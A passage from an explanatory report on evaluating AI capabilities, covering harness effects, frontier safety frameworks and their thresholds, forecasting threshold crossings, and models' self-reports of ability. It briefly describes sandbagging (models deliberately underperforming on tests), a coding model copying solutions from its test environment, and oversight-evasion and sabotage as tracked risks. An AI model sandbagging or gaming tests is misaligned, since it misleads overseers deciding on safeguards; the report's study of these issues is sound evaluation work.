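rs + f(1 − s).

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. A model that succeeds 60% of the time scores 54.4%, and fewer than 1% of its passes are wrong answers. A model that succeeds 2% of the time scores 2.8%, and about a third of its passes are wrong answers.

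### The software around the model

The harness can change a score as much as a new model does. Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified with three harnesses. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the choice of harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that requires no tools, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and settings.

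An openly available model's score also depends on which company runs it. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers, and the model scored about 80% through some and below 40% through others. Causes of such differences included empty or shortened responses, token limits lower than advertised, and settings that did not reach the model. These problems tended to affect new models more, so tests run in the first days after a release may badly understate what a model can do.

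A harness can also inflate scores. IQuest-Coder outscored much larger models on SWE-bench because its test environment contained the project's later history, and the model copied the solutions from it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding similar copying.

Before trusting a low score, a tester can try to reproduce a published result with the same model. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety tried to reproduce OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 and repaired faults in the test software. A match shows that the set-up works about as well as the developer's, but a better harness might still raise the score. Trying several harnesses gives a better idea of what a model can do, while using the same one for every model makes comparisons easier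 to interpret.

### Models that try less hard

A model may also recognise a test and deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Its low score then looks like a lack of ability. Clearer instructions, a better grader or a larger budget may not reveal an ability that the model withholds, and repeated attempts are not independent if the model withholds it every time. But a low score is weak evidence of sandbagging, because faulty tests and harnesses also produce low scores, and testers can check for those faults directly.

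## Capability thresholds in safety decisions

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when they cannot be sure that a low score reflects low capability. The largest companies set out how they decide in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their time.) METR compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In most of them, the developer describes dangerous levels of capability, called thresholds, and uses test results to decide whether a model has crossed one.

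Comparing a model's capability with a threshold can hide progress below it, just as a pass mark can on a single task. Whether partial and low-level capabilities affect safety decisions therefore depends on what a framework requires before a model reaches the threshold.

### From a described danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, sets out a process with five steps:

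1. **Describe the danger.** A model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
2. **Choose proxy tests.** OpenAI cannot ask novices to build a weapon, so it tests knowledge and troubleshooting at five stages of the process.
3. **Set a score that raises concern.** Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the danger level.
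4. **Judge the evidence.** A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores and their reliability. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as expert testing or laboratory trials.
5. **Apply safeguards.** A model with High capability needs them before release. A model at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development.

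The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision.

In the first step, OpenAI deliberately excludes all but severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The later steps can miss evidence of capability, for example if the proxy tests are too hard or the token budget is too small. OpenAI accepts that any one round of elicitation gives a lower bound on capability and says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments. It does not explain how, so a reader cannot tell how far below an indicative threshold a score must be before the company treats the model as safe.

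### What the frameworks require below the threshold

If no automated test reaches its indicative threshold, OpenAI's advisory group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. However, if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards before any formal finding.

OpenAI's first framework also had "Low" and "Medium" levels. The company dropped them in 2025 because they had played no operational role. A commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that these levels had helped people think about how capable different models were, even if no safeguard depended on them. OpenAI's commitment to publish its test results for major releases partly makes up for the loss, since readers can follow the scores themselves.

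Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit provisions for early warning. For each "Critical Capability Level", the company sets an *alert threshold*, meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan may be to raise the alert threshold, if the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Google DeepMind can also test more often if progress speeds up. The framework does not give the alert scores or the size of the buffer.

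In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels", which lie below the critical ones and call for proportionate safeguards. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear help that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Another covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" that they could undermine human control. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level. A model that reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level counts as an acceptable risk, although Google DeepMind (2025) had written that it also applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels.

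The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets no tests or scores in advance. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes Risk Reports that discuss capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards together. Evidence of capabilities below a threshold can appear in these reports, but no particular score requires the company to act.

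Anthropic's earlier policies included a margin. The first promised a "6x scaling buffer", but in October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged in its public change log that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It added that no current technique could predict such a buffer with confidence. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, without specifying a number.

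| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that raises concern | Indicative threshold, a sign of a possible crossing | Alert threshold, a sign that a crossing may come soon | None fixed in advance |
| Safety margin | None stated | A buffer of unstated size | None fixed |
| Lower levels | High lies below Critical | Tracked levels in two areas | Two levels for chemical and biological weapons |
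| If the model is below every level | The advisory group may recommend no further action | The risk counts as acceptable | The evidence can inform a Risk Report |

Early warning is hardest for automated AI research. One of Google DeepMind's critical levels requires that a model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, so the company can confirm that a model has reached this level only after the speed-up has happened. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic says earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible", but has not set any for this area.

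### Three verdicts of "not reached"

Developers can use scores below a threshold to predict when a later model will cross it. Suppose a developer treats a capability threshold as reached when a model passes at least 50% of a set of tasks, and three successive models score 2%, 10% and 40%. The developer would report "not reached" for all three, but the scores suggest that the next model will cross the threshold.

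Percentages are a poor scale for this forecast, because an equal gain in ability moves a score much less near 0% than near 50%. *Log-odds* correct for this. If p is the success rate, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is zero at 50% and negative below it.

| Model | Score | Odds of success | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 | |
| Second | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 1.69 |
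| Third | 40% | 2 to 3 | −0.41 | 1.79 |
| Fourth (forecast) | 79% | 3.8 to 1 | 1.34 | 1.74 |

The score rose by 8 percentage points and then by 30, but the two increases are nearly equal in log-odds. Another increase of average size in log-odds would bring the fourth model to about 79%.

The developer could have predicted this one model earlier. After the second report, a straight line through the percentages would have added 8 points per model and reached 50% only with the seventh model. A straight line through the log-odds would have given 38% for the third model and 77% for the fourth.

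This method assumes steady progress on tasks of similar difficulty. Under the two-parameter model of item response theory, log-odds then rise in proportion to ability. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the steps less regular, and faulty tasks can stop scores from rising much above the threshold. Low scores are also imprecise. On 50 tasks, a score of 2% is a single pass, consistent with true success rates from about 0.05% to 11%. The forecast of 79% could be far off, but the fourth model needs less than a quarter of the average step to reach 50%, so crossing the threshold is likely unless progress nearly stops.

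The same arithmetic can set an alert threshold. One average step below 50% is 15%, and two steps below is 3%. The third model would have triggered an alert set at 15%, one release before scores were expected to cross 50%. An alert set at 45% would have given no warning, because no model scored between 45% and 50%.

Even a well-placed alert threshold can produce errors on a small test. On 50 tasks, a model needs at least eight passes to score 15% or more. A model with a true success rate of 10% would trigger the alert about 12% of the time, while one with a true rate of 20% would miss it about 19% of the time. Developers can reduce both errors by using more tasks or repeating them. They also have to compare how much warning the alert gives with the time needed to build safeguards, since an alert that comes one model ahead may give only a few months' notice.

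### How gaps in testing delay detection

A forecast like this requires tests that weaker AI systems can partly pass. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a mathematical model to study what happens without such tests. They place danger on a single scale and assume that testers can order their tests along it. Each part of the scale has a *test sensitivity*, which is how readily the tests there detect an AI system that has reached that level. The testers estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

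If the sensitivity has a constant value k, the chance that testers have still not noticed a crossing when the system is a distance d past the threshold is

e^(−kd).

Testers miss a system one unit past the threshold 14% of the time with a sensitivity of 2 and 61% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.5.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and progress of one unit per period. They compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, and then let the sensitivity drop sharply above level 6, as it might if nobody had built harder tests.

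| Tests | Average delay when testers detect the crossing | Chance they never detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 periods | almost none |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 periods | just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above | just under 0.5 periods | about 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above | 1.27 periods | about 40% |

For the weak tests, the average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 periods when testing above level 6 gets worse, because many late detections become complete misses, which the average leaves out. Anyone who judges a testing programme by the average delay for the crossings it detected would mistake this for an improvement.

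Testers can also concentrate on severe dangers and neglect the levels below. When Bova and colleagues put nearly all the sensitivity above level 6, the average delay rose by about one period. The estimate was also far too low before the crossing, so decision-makers would have had little reason to prepare. A developer whose tests are all as hard as the capability threshold faces a similar problem. If a suite has no tests between levels 4 and 7, nobody can detect a crossing of level 5 until the system reaches level 7, two periods later.

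Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current estimate of what systems can do and tests for more severe dangers. Their numbers are illustrative, and a single scale poorly describes models with uneven skills, but the effect of a gap in testing does not depend on the exact numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a real gap in biology, where most tests measure knowledge and planning, while the later, more practical stages of an attack lack agreed tests.

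Detecting that a system has crossed a threshold is also not enough by itself. One obstacle that Bova and colleagues list is a company on a tight deadline dismissing the first warnings as false positives. Even if its testers notice the crossing quickly, the company still treats the system as safer than it is.

### A capability level from success at each difficulty

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) proposes a way to report how far a model is from a threshold. Irregular sells security evaluations of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in methods that need many of them. The method has four steps:

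1. Sort the tasks into difficulty levels.
2. Run each task several times.
3. Plot the success rate at each level.
4. Find the difficulty at which the curve falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

Suppose a model's success rates at five levels of difficulty are 95%, 70%, 25%, 5% and 0%. If its capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to 10%, linear interpolation between levels 3 and 4 gives 3.75. If experts consider level 4 dangerous, the model is a quarter of a level short. With a cut-off of 50%, its capability level would be about 2.4, and the same model would seem much further from danger. A low cut-off is appropriate when attackers can try many times, for the same reasons that favour pass@k over a single attempt.

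A low cut-off also makes the result sensitive to a few successes. If the 5% at level 4 comes from one pass in 20 attempts, a second pass would raise the rate to 10% and put the model exactly at the dangerous level. Testers should therefore publish an interval around the level, as well as the curve used to calculate it. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information but argues that decision-makers often need one.

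The company then combines the levels for different skills. Each route to harm requires certain skills at certain levels, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements for any one route. In Irregular's example, a model that can only write deceptive emails poses no threat of an autonomous attack on a large corporate network. The risk is much greater if the model also has basic knowledge of how to exploit systems and move between them. A modest improvement in one weak skill can therefore be enough to meet the requirements for a route, which is a good reason to record skills that are still well below a dangerous level. The method leaves out skills that a human partner could supply, unless the analysts write separate requirements for people and models working together.

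### Triggering safeguards at the first full success

Anterola and colleagues propose a much lower threshold for cyberattacks, one that would apply to every company. They start from expected harm, which for each type of attack is

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. A million attempts with a 2% success rate cause as much expected harm as 100,000 attempts with a 20% success rate, provided that each success does equal damage. A success rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore matter a great deal once many people have access to the model.

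One proposal would require a company to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero. Testers would give every model the same harness and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, and they would register the number of trials in advance.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
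| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues give these figures, with the GPT-5.5 result taken from OpenAI's system card. The rule would have applied only to the last two models. Anterola and colleagues prefer "any completion" to a cut-off such as 5% because it marks a visible change and nobody has to defend a particular number.

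Their definition of "distinguishable from zero" does not prevent them from acting on one lucky run, although it is meant to. It requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, which is true after any single success, so in practice the rule requires only one completion. One completion in ten trials gives a lower bound of about 0.25%, and one in 1,000 would still give a bound above zero.

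The number of trials then determines how sensitive the rule is. The table shows how often this rule, and a stricter one requiring two completions, would apply to models with different true completion rates.

| True completion rate | At least one in 10 trials | At least two in 10 trials | At least one in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 2% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | over 99% |
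| 20% | 89% | 62% | almost 100% |

In ten trials, a model that completes the attack 5% of the time would usually stay below even this low threshold. Fixing the number of trials in advance stops a company from running fewer to avoid reaching the threshold, but ten is too few if a completion rate of a few percent would be dangerous.

A low threshold also produces false alarms. A fault in the simulation might make a model appear to have finished the task when it has not. If this happened in 1% of trials, it would trigger the rule in about 10% of ten-trial tests and 39% of fifty-trial tests. Such errors are easy to correct, because completions are rare at first and an expert can read the record of each one.

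A genuine completion by a model that poses little danger outside the test has worse consequences. AISI's network has no active defenders, so a model may finish the simulated attack and still fail against a well-protected company. The developer might respond to the result by delaying a release, restricting access or refusing legitimate requests from people who defend networks. Google DeepMind cites this kind of drawback as a reason against the strictest protection of models with critical cyber capability. It argues that automated defences could limit the damage if someone stole such a model.

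If 5 of 100 models are dangerous and the rule flags all five along with 20 harmless ones, four in five alarms are false. The rule is still worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than four times as much harm as applying safeguards to a harmless one, assuming that the safeguards work. A catastrophic risk easily meets that condition, but a minor one may not. The real rate of false alarms is unknown because the table includes too few models to estimate it.

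Anterola and colleagues estimate that making a model like Mythos Preview publicly available would cause about $68 billion in harm a year. They present this figure as an illustration, since most of the inputs are their own assumptions and the calculation leaves out the benefits to defenders. They write that the trigger does not depend on the figure. They describe the trigger as a minimum for closer scrutiny, leave the release decision to a fuller assessment, and propose higher levels for more capable models. Those levels are necessary because a trigger at the first completion cannot distinguish a model that finishes once from one that finishes every time.

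The trigger still does not count partial progress. An alert based on completed steps could have prompted earlier preparations, with stronger safeguards becoming compulsory only at full completion.

### The missing decision rule

A threshold gives outsiders little assurance if they cannot tell which results would count as crossing it. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety or what result would change their conclusion.

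OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman points out that these scores seem to suggest a dangerous ability, and that OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise.

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages of creating such a threat. That statement would also be true of a model that helped with only some stages or only some of the time. The company reported scores on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human performance. Readers could not tell how much partial or occasional help the company would tolerate.

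Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests mattered for the decision. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had written that one biology test was no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it said the models were below that test's threshold but did not repeat the warning.

Scoring choices can change how close a model appears to be to a threshold. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, and later reported about 0.72 when it gave the model several attempts. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if one of ten attempts succeeded, because it expected that developers could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. By 2025, it gave models a single attempt on AI research tasks. Stein-Perlman considers several attempts more realistic.

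A low score can be convincing without a published cut-off. Stein-Perlman grants that Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous. The criticism applies most strongly to high or middling scores, where the conclusion depends on how the company interprets them. A fixed cut-off also has drawbacks, because the test may turn out to be faulty or too easy. The company could still state in advance what result would change its conclusion, and explain any later change to the test.

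### Acting before a threshold is confirmed

Since 2025, companies have sometimes applied stronger safeguards without firm evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, a practice called *precautionary classification*. In May 2025, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

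In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a higher level. After early tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stricter isolation and access controls, monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra, and a pause on internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still described the evidence as preliminary.

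These steps were less severe than the framework's rule for a confirmed Critical model, which is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had created an intermediate response that its written thresholds do not define. Such a response is useful when a result is uncertain, but the August 7 announcement gave no test scores, and outsiders could not tell why the company had changed its assessment from "High" to "cannot rule out Critical".

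Anthropic took a similar course on automated research. Its earlier policy required a report on the risk of sabotage by misaligned models once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like, including a staff survey. It published a sabotage report anyway, and had already promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This commitment is easier to check than a judgement about whether a threshold can be ruled out, because it compares new models with a named older one.

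Precautionary decisions partly answer Stein-Perlman's criticism because they show that incomplete evidence can change what a company does, but outsiders still cannot tell when the next one is due. Practice also differs between companies. When GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's attack more often, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so did not require a similar step. Anthropic may have taken precautions anyway.

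Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons show how much can depend on the wording of a threshold. The lower level concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic kept the precautionary safeguards for this level in place for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, although it wrote that being confident whether a model had passed the level was hard. At the time, the higher level concerned significant help to better-resourced groups seeking weapons with effects far beyond those of past catastrophes. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 had not reached this level, but also wrote that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave such groups significant help, and that this reading did not match the risk it was worried about.

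In May 2026, Anthropic revised the higher threshold. By the July version, it covered models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, so that a well-funded team could carry out the whole process without recruiting one. This wording is more precise than "significant help", and it avoids placing nearly every recent model above the threshold. It also moves models with partial capability below the threshold, such as those that can replace an expert at some stages but not others.

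Such help can still raise the risk. If a project needs several stages to succeed in turn, doubling the chance of success at one stage doubles the chance for the whole project, even if the model doesn't help with the others. The increase may be unimportant if the other stages remain almost impossible, as Anterola and colleagues note, but a team that already has most of the skills may need help with only one stage. Anthropic's safeguards for the lower level continue to apply to such a model. It would not trigger the extension that Anthropic plans for the higher level, which would apply equally strong protections to a wider range of uses, including those most relevant to expert teams.

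## What models report about their own abilities

Every remedy described so far needs more testing, such as easier tasks, repeated attempts or larger budgets. Asking the model what it can do takes much less work. A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own ability, and a model that failed every task in a test might correctly report that it could do easier ones. Schools and governments have long asked people about their own abilities, and the accuracy of their answers gives some idea of how accurate models' self-reports might be.

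### Can-do questionnaires for people

The Common European Framework of Reference, which the Council of Europe published in 2001, describes six levels of language skill in statements that learners can apply to themselves. At the lowest level, a learner can understand familiar names, words and very simple sentences, for example on a poster. Someone who would score zero on a university entrance exam in French can truthfully tick that statement. The US Census Bureau asks people who speak another language at home how well they speak English. The four possible answers range from "very well" to "not at all", so the survey also distinguishes a little English from none. Many censuses ask whether each person can read and write a short, simple statement about everyday life.

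Language learners' ratings of their own skills partly predict their test scores. Steven Ross's 1998 meta-analysis found average correlations of 0.65 for listening, 0.61 for reading, 0.55 for speaking and 0.52 for writing. Li and Zhang's 2021 meta-analysis of 67 studies found an overall correlation of about 0.47. If ratings and scores both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.47 means that, of two random learners, the one who rates themselves higher also has the higher score about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

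A correlation shows how well people's ratings rank them, but not whether the ratings are too high or too low. In the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey in the United States, between two thirds and three quarters of adults at the lowest of five levels said they could read or write English well or very well. Some may have judged their skill against the little reading their lives required, and others may have been embarrassed. MacIntyre, Noels and Clément found in 1997 that anxious students of French tended to underrate their skill, while relaxed students tended to overrate it.

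Ross also found that learners judged themselves more accurately on skills they had practised in class. This is a reason to use concrete statements, such as "I can read a bus timetable", rather than general ones, such as "I read well". But most of these correlations come from groups with a wide range of skill. They would probably be lower among people who all scored near zero on a test, where a questionnaire is most needed to supplement the scores.

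### Will you succeed at this task?

Researchers have asked language models whether they will succeed at a particular task, how capable they are in a whole domain, and whether their answers would change if the prompt changed. Most of the research concerns the first question.

As with people, a model's estimates of its own success can be wrong in level or in ranking. *Overconfidence* is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model can do gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it can't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

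Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. They told each model not to solve the task, warned it that failing later would have very serious consequences, and asked for its probability of success. In separate runs, the models attempted the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, although the Claude models did improve from one to the next.

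A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one. It could decline any offer and could see its earlier results. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could do exactly half of them on average, so accepting every offer would earn nothing. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, accepting only about half of the offers, and made a profit, but it got no better at ranking the tasks it could do above those it could not. This was also an easy test of ranking, because the models in the original group had either all solved a given task or all failed it, and a general sense of which problems are hard would have been enough.

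In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after every action. The estimates did not reliably improve as the models worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote the patch, and another estimated the chance of success either before the attempt (with access to the project's files) or after it (with the finished patch).

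| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the patch seemed to make the ranking slightly worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the model more confident. Asking the models to look for bugs first lowered their estimates and improved the ranking for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT.

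Part of the measured overconfidence may come from faulty grading. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, and some of those reject correct patches. A model that correctly expected its patch to work would look overconfident on those tasks. But even if every broken task had this fault, faulty grading would explain only about 30 points, and the gaps in the table range from 34 to 55.

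A tester who knows a model's results on some tasks can correct its overconfidence with a formula. A standard correction nearly eliminated overconfidence in GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates. Such a formula doesn't change how the estimates rank the tasks, so poor ranking is the more serious problem. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, so they gave almost no information about which tasks it could do.

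Small models may estimate their own abilities less accurately. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares predicted and actual success on two sets of command-line tasks. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 points, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its by 38 and 41. Every model lowered its predictions on the harder set, but by less than its success rate fell. This makes self-reports less useful for correcting test scores, since scores are most likely to understate ability when weak models take hard tests.

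In one informal, unreviewed experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 strongly underestimated its ability to multiply large numbers without tools. The 12 problems used pairs of numbers with 3 to 14 digits each. At first the model put its chance of solving the largest problems below 1%, gave up on them, and solved 4 of the 12. When the prompt required it to attempt every problem and check each answer with a second method, it solved all 12, but still stated a confidence below 1% on the largest. The experiment used four runs per condition, excluded one run as an outlier, and took place in an ordinary chat interface. It shows that a model can deny an ability that a different prompt brings out, but not how often this happens.

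### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to find out whether it can do a task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics, science and social reasoning. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: the effort required, its understanding, its ability, the pleasantness of the task, its self-esteem, the task's relevance to its goals, and finally its confidence.

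Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted success at least as well as confidence. Effort was most often the best predictor, with high effort predicting failure. For the proprietary models, the best single rating had an AUROC 10.1 points higher than confidence on standard tasks and 6.7 points higher on hard ones. For the open models, the gains were 8.4 and 8.9 points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favours ratings that did well by chance. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little.

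Self-reported effort worked best on tasks that need reasoning, while self-reported ability and confidence worked best on tasks that need recall. This may be because a model can infer from the problem or the length of its own working that many steps were necessary, whereas writing a wrong fact takes no more effort than writing a correct one.

Averaging the seven ratings gave worse predictions than confidence alone. Combining them with a statistical model raised AUROC by an average of 5 to 17 points, depending on the combination method, the group of models and the task difficulty, except in one case where the gain was 3 points. But a statistical model has to be trained on tasks whose results are known. If a faulty grader or a short budget distorted those results, the model would learn to predict the distortions too.

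The model gave the main ratings after answering, so they can't replace an attempt. They could still help a tester decide which failures to examine. If a model fails a task it rated easy, the tester could check the answer format and the grader before recording a lack of ability. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that reflecting on effort and ability before a task gave a more reliable signal of whether to attempt it.

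### How able are you in this domain?

Questions about a whole domain are closer to the can-do questionnaires. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in 20 school and university subjects, then compared the estimates with the models' actual accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Eleven of the 18 models underestimated their accuracy on average.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Average error of the estimate (points) |
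|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | +20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +25.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.2 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimated its accuracy at roughly 25%, the expected score from random guessing on questions with four options. The Claude figures are less certain because they exclude answers that could not be scored. Claude Opus 4.7 had such answers on more than half of the 2,500 questions, and if they counted as failures, it would have overestimated its accuracy.

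The difficulty of the tests may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that models are overconfident. A model that always gave itself a 70% chance of success would be overconfident by 35 points on a test where it succeeds 35% of the time, and underconfident by 23 points on one where it succeeds 93% of the time. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The direction of the error is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can assess its own abilities.

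Yin and colleagues also measured how well the estimates matched the differences between subjects, after removing any overall bias. The typical error per subject was about 25 points for the weakest models and about 10 points for many of the strongest. Much of this error may come from noise in the results rather than in the estimates. Each comparison used a session of 50 questions, which is an average of two or three per subject if the session covers all 20 subjects.

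Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked whether such estimates contain information specific to the model giving them. They compared 12 models or model settings on nine evaluations, most of which measured behaviour such as giving in to a user's objections. One measured capability across subjects. The table shows how well different sources predicted which subjects a model would do well in.

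| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's results |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description only | 0.06 |
| The model's report about itself, with the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model's report about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' reports about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured results | 0.83 |

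A model's report about itself was hardly a better guide to its abilities than its report about AI in general, and other models' test results were by far the best guide. Self-knowledge could add little here, since only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. Still, the result suggests that testers can compare a model with similar ones instead of asking it. If it fails at something that comparable models do well, they have a reason to look for a fault in the set-up.

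General questionnaires about competence are even less useful. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a scale that psychologists use to measure *self-efficacy*, people's belief that they can cope with challenges. The scale has ten statements, each rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 10 to 40. Most models scored below the human average of about 30. Across three rounds of the same questions, 95% of ratings were identical, but the scores did not track ability. Qwen3-30B scored 10, the minimum, when it had no task to do, and 30 after answering three mathematics questions.

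The study was a weak test of the link between self-ratings and ability, because every model answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly. Identical scores can't reveal a correlation, whether they are all perfect or all zero. Only the third task, writing three summaries, separated the models. The ratings also depended heavily on how the statements were worded. Nearly every model gave its lowest rating to a statement about getting what it wants when someone opposes it, and most gave their highest to one about finding several solutions to a problem. These ratings may reflect how an AI assistant ought to sound rather than what the models can do.

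### Would your answer change if the prompt changed?

A low score often reflects the prompt or answer format rather than the model's ability. If models could predict how a change in the prompt would affect their answers, testers could ask them which changes to try.

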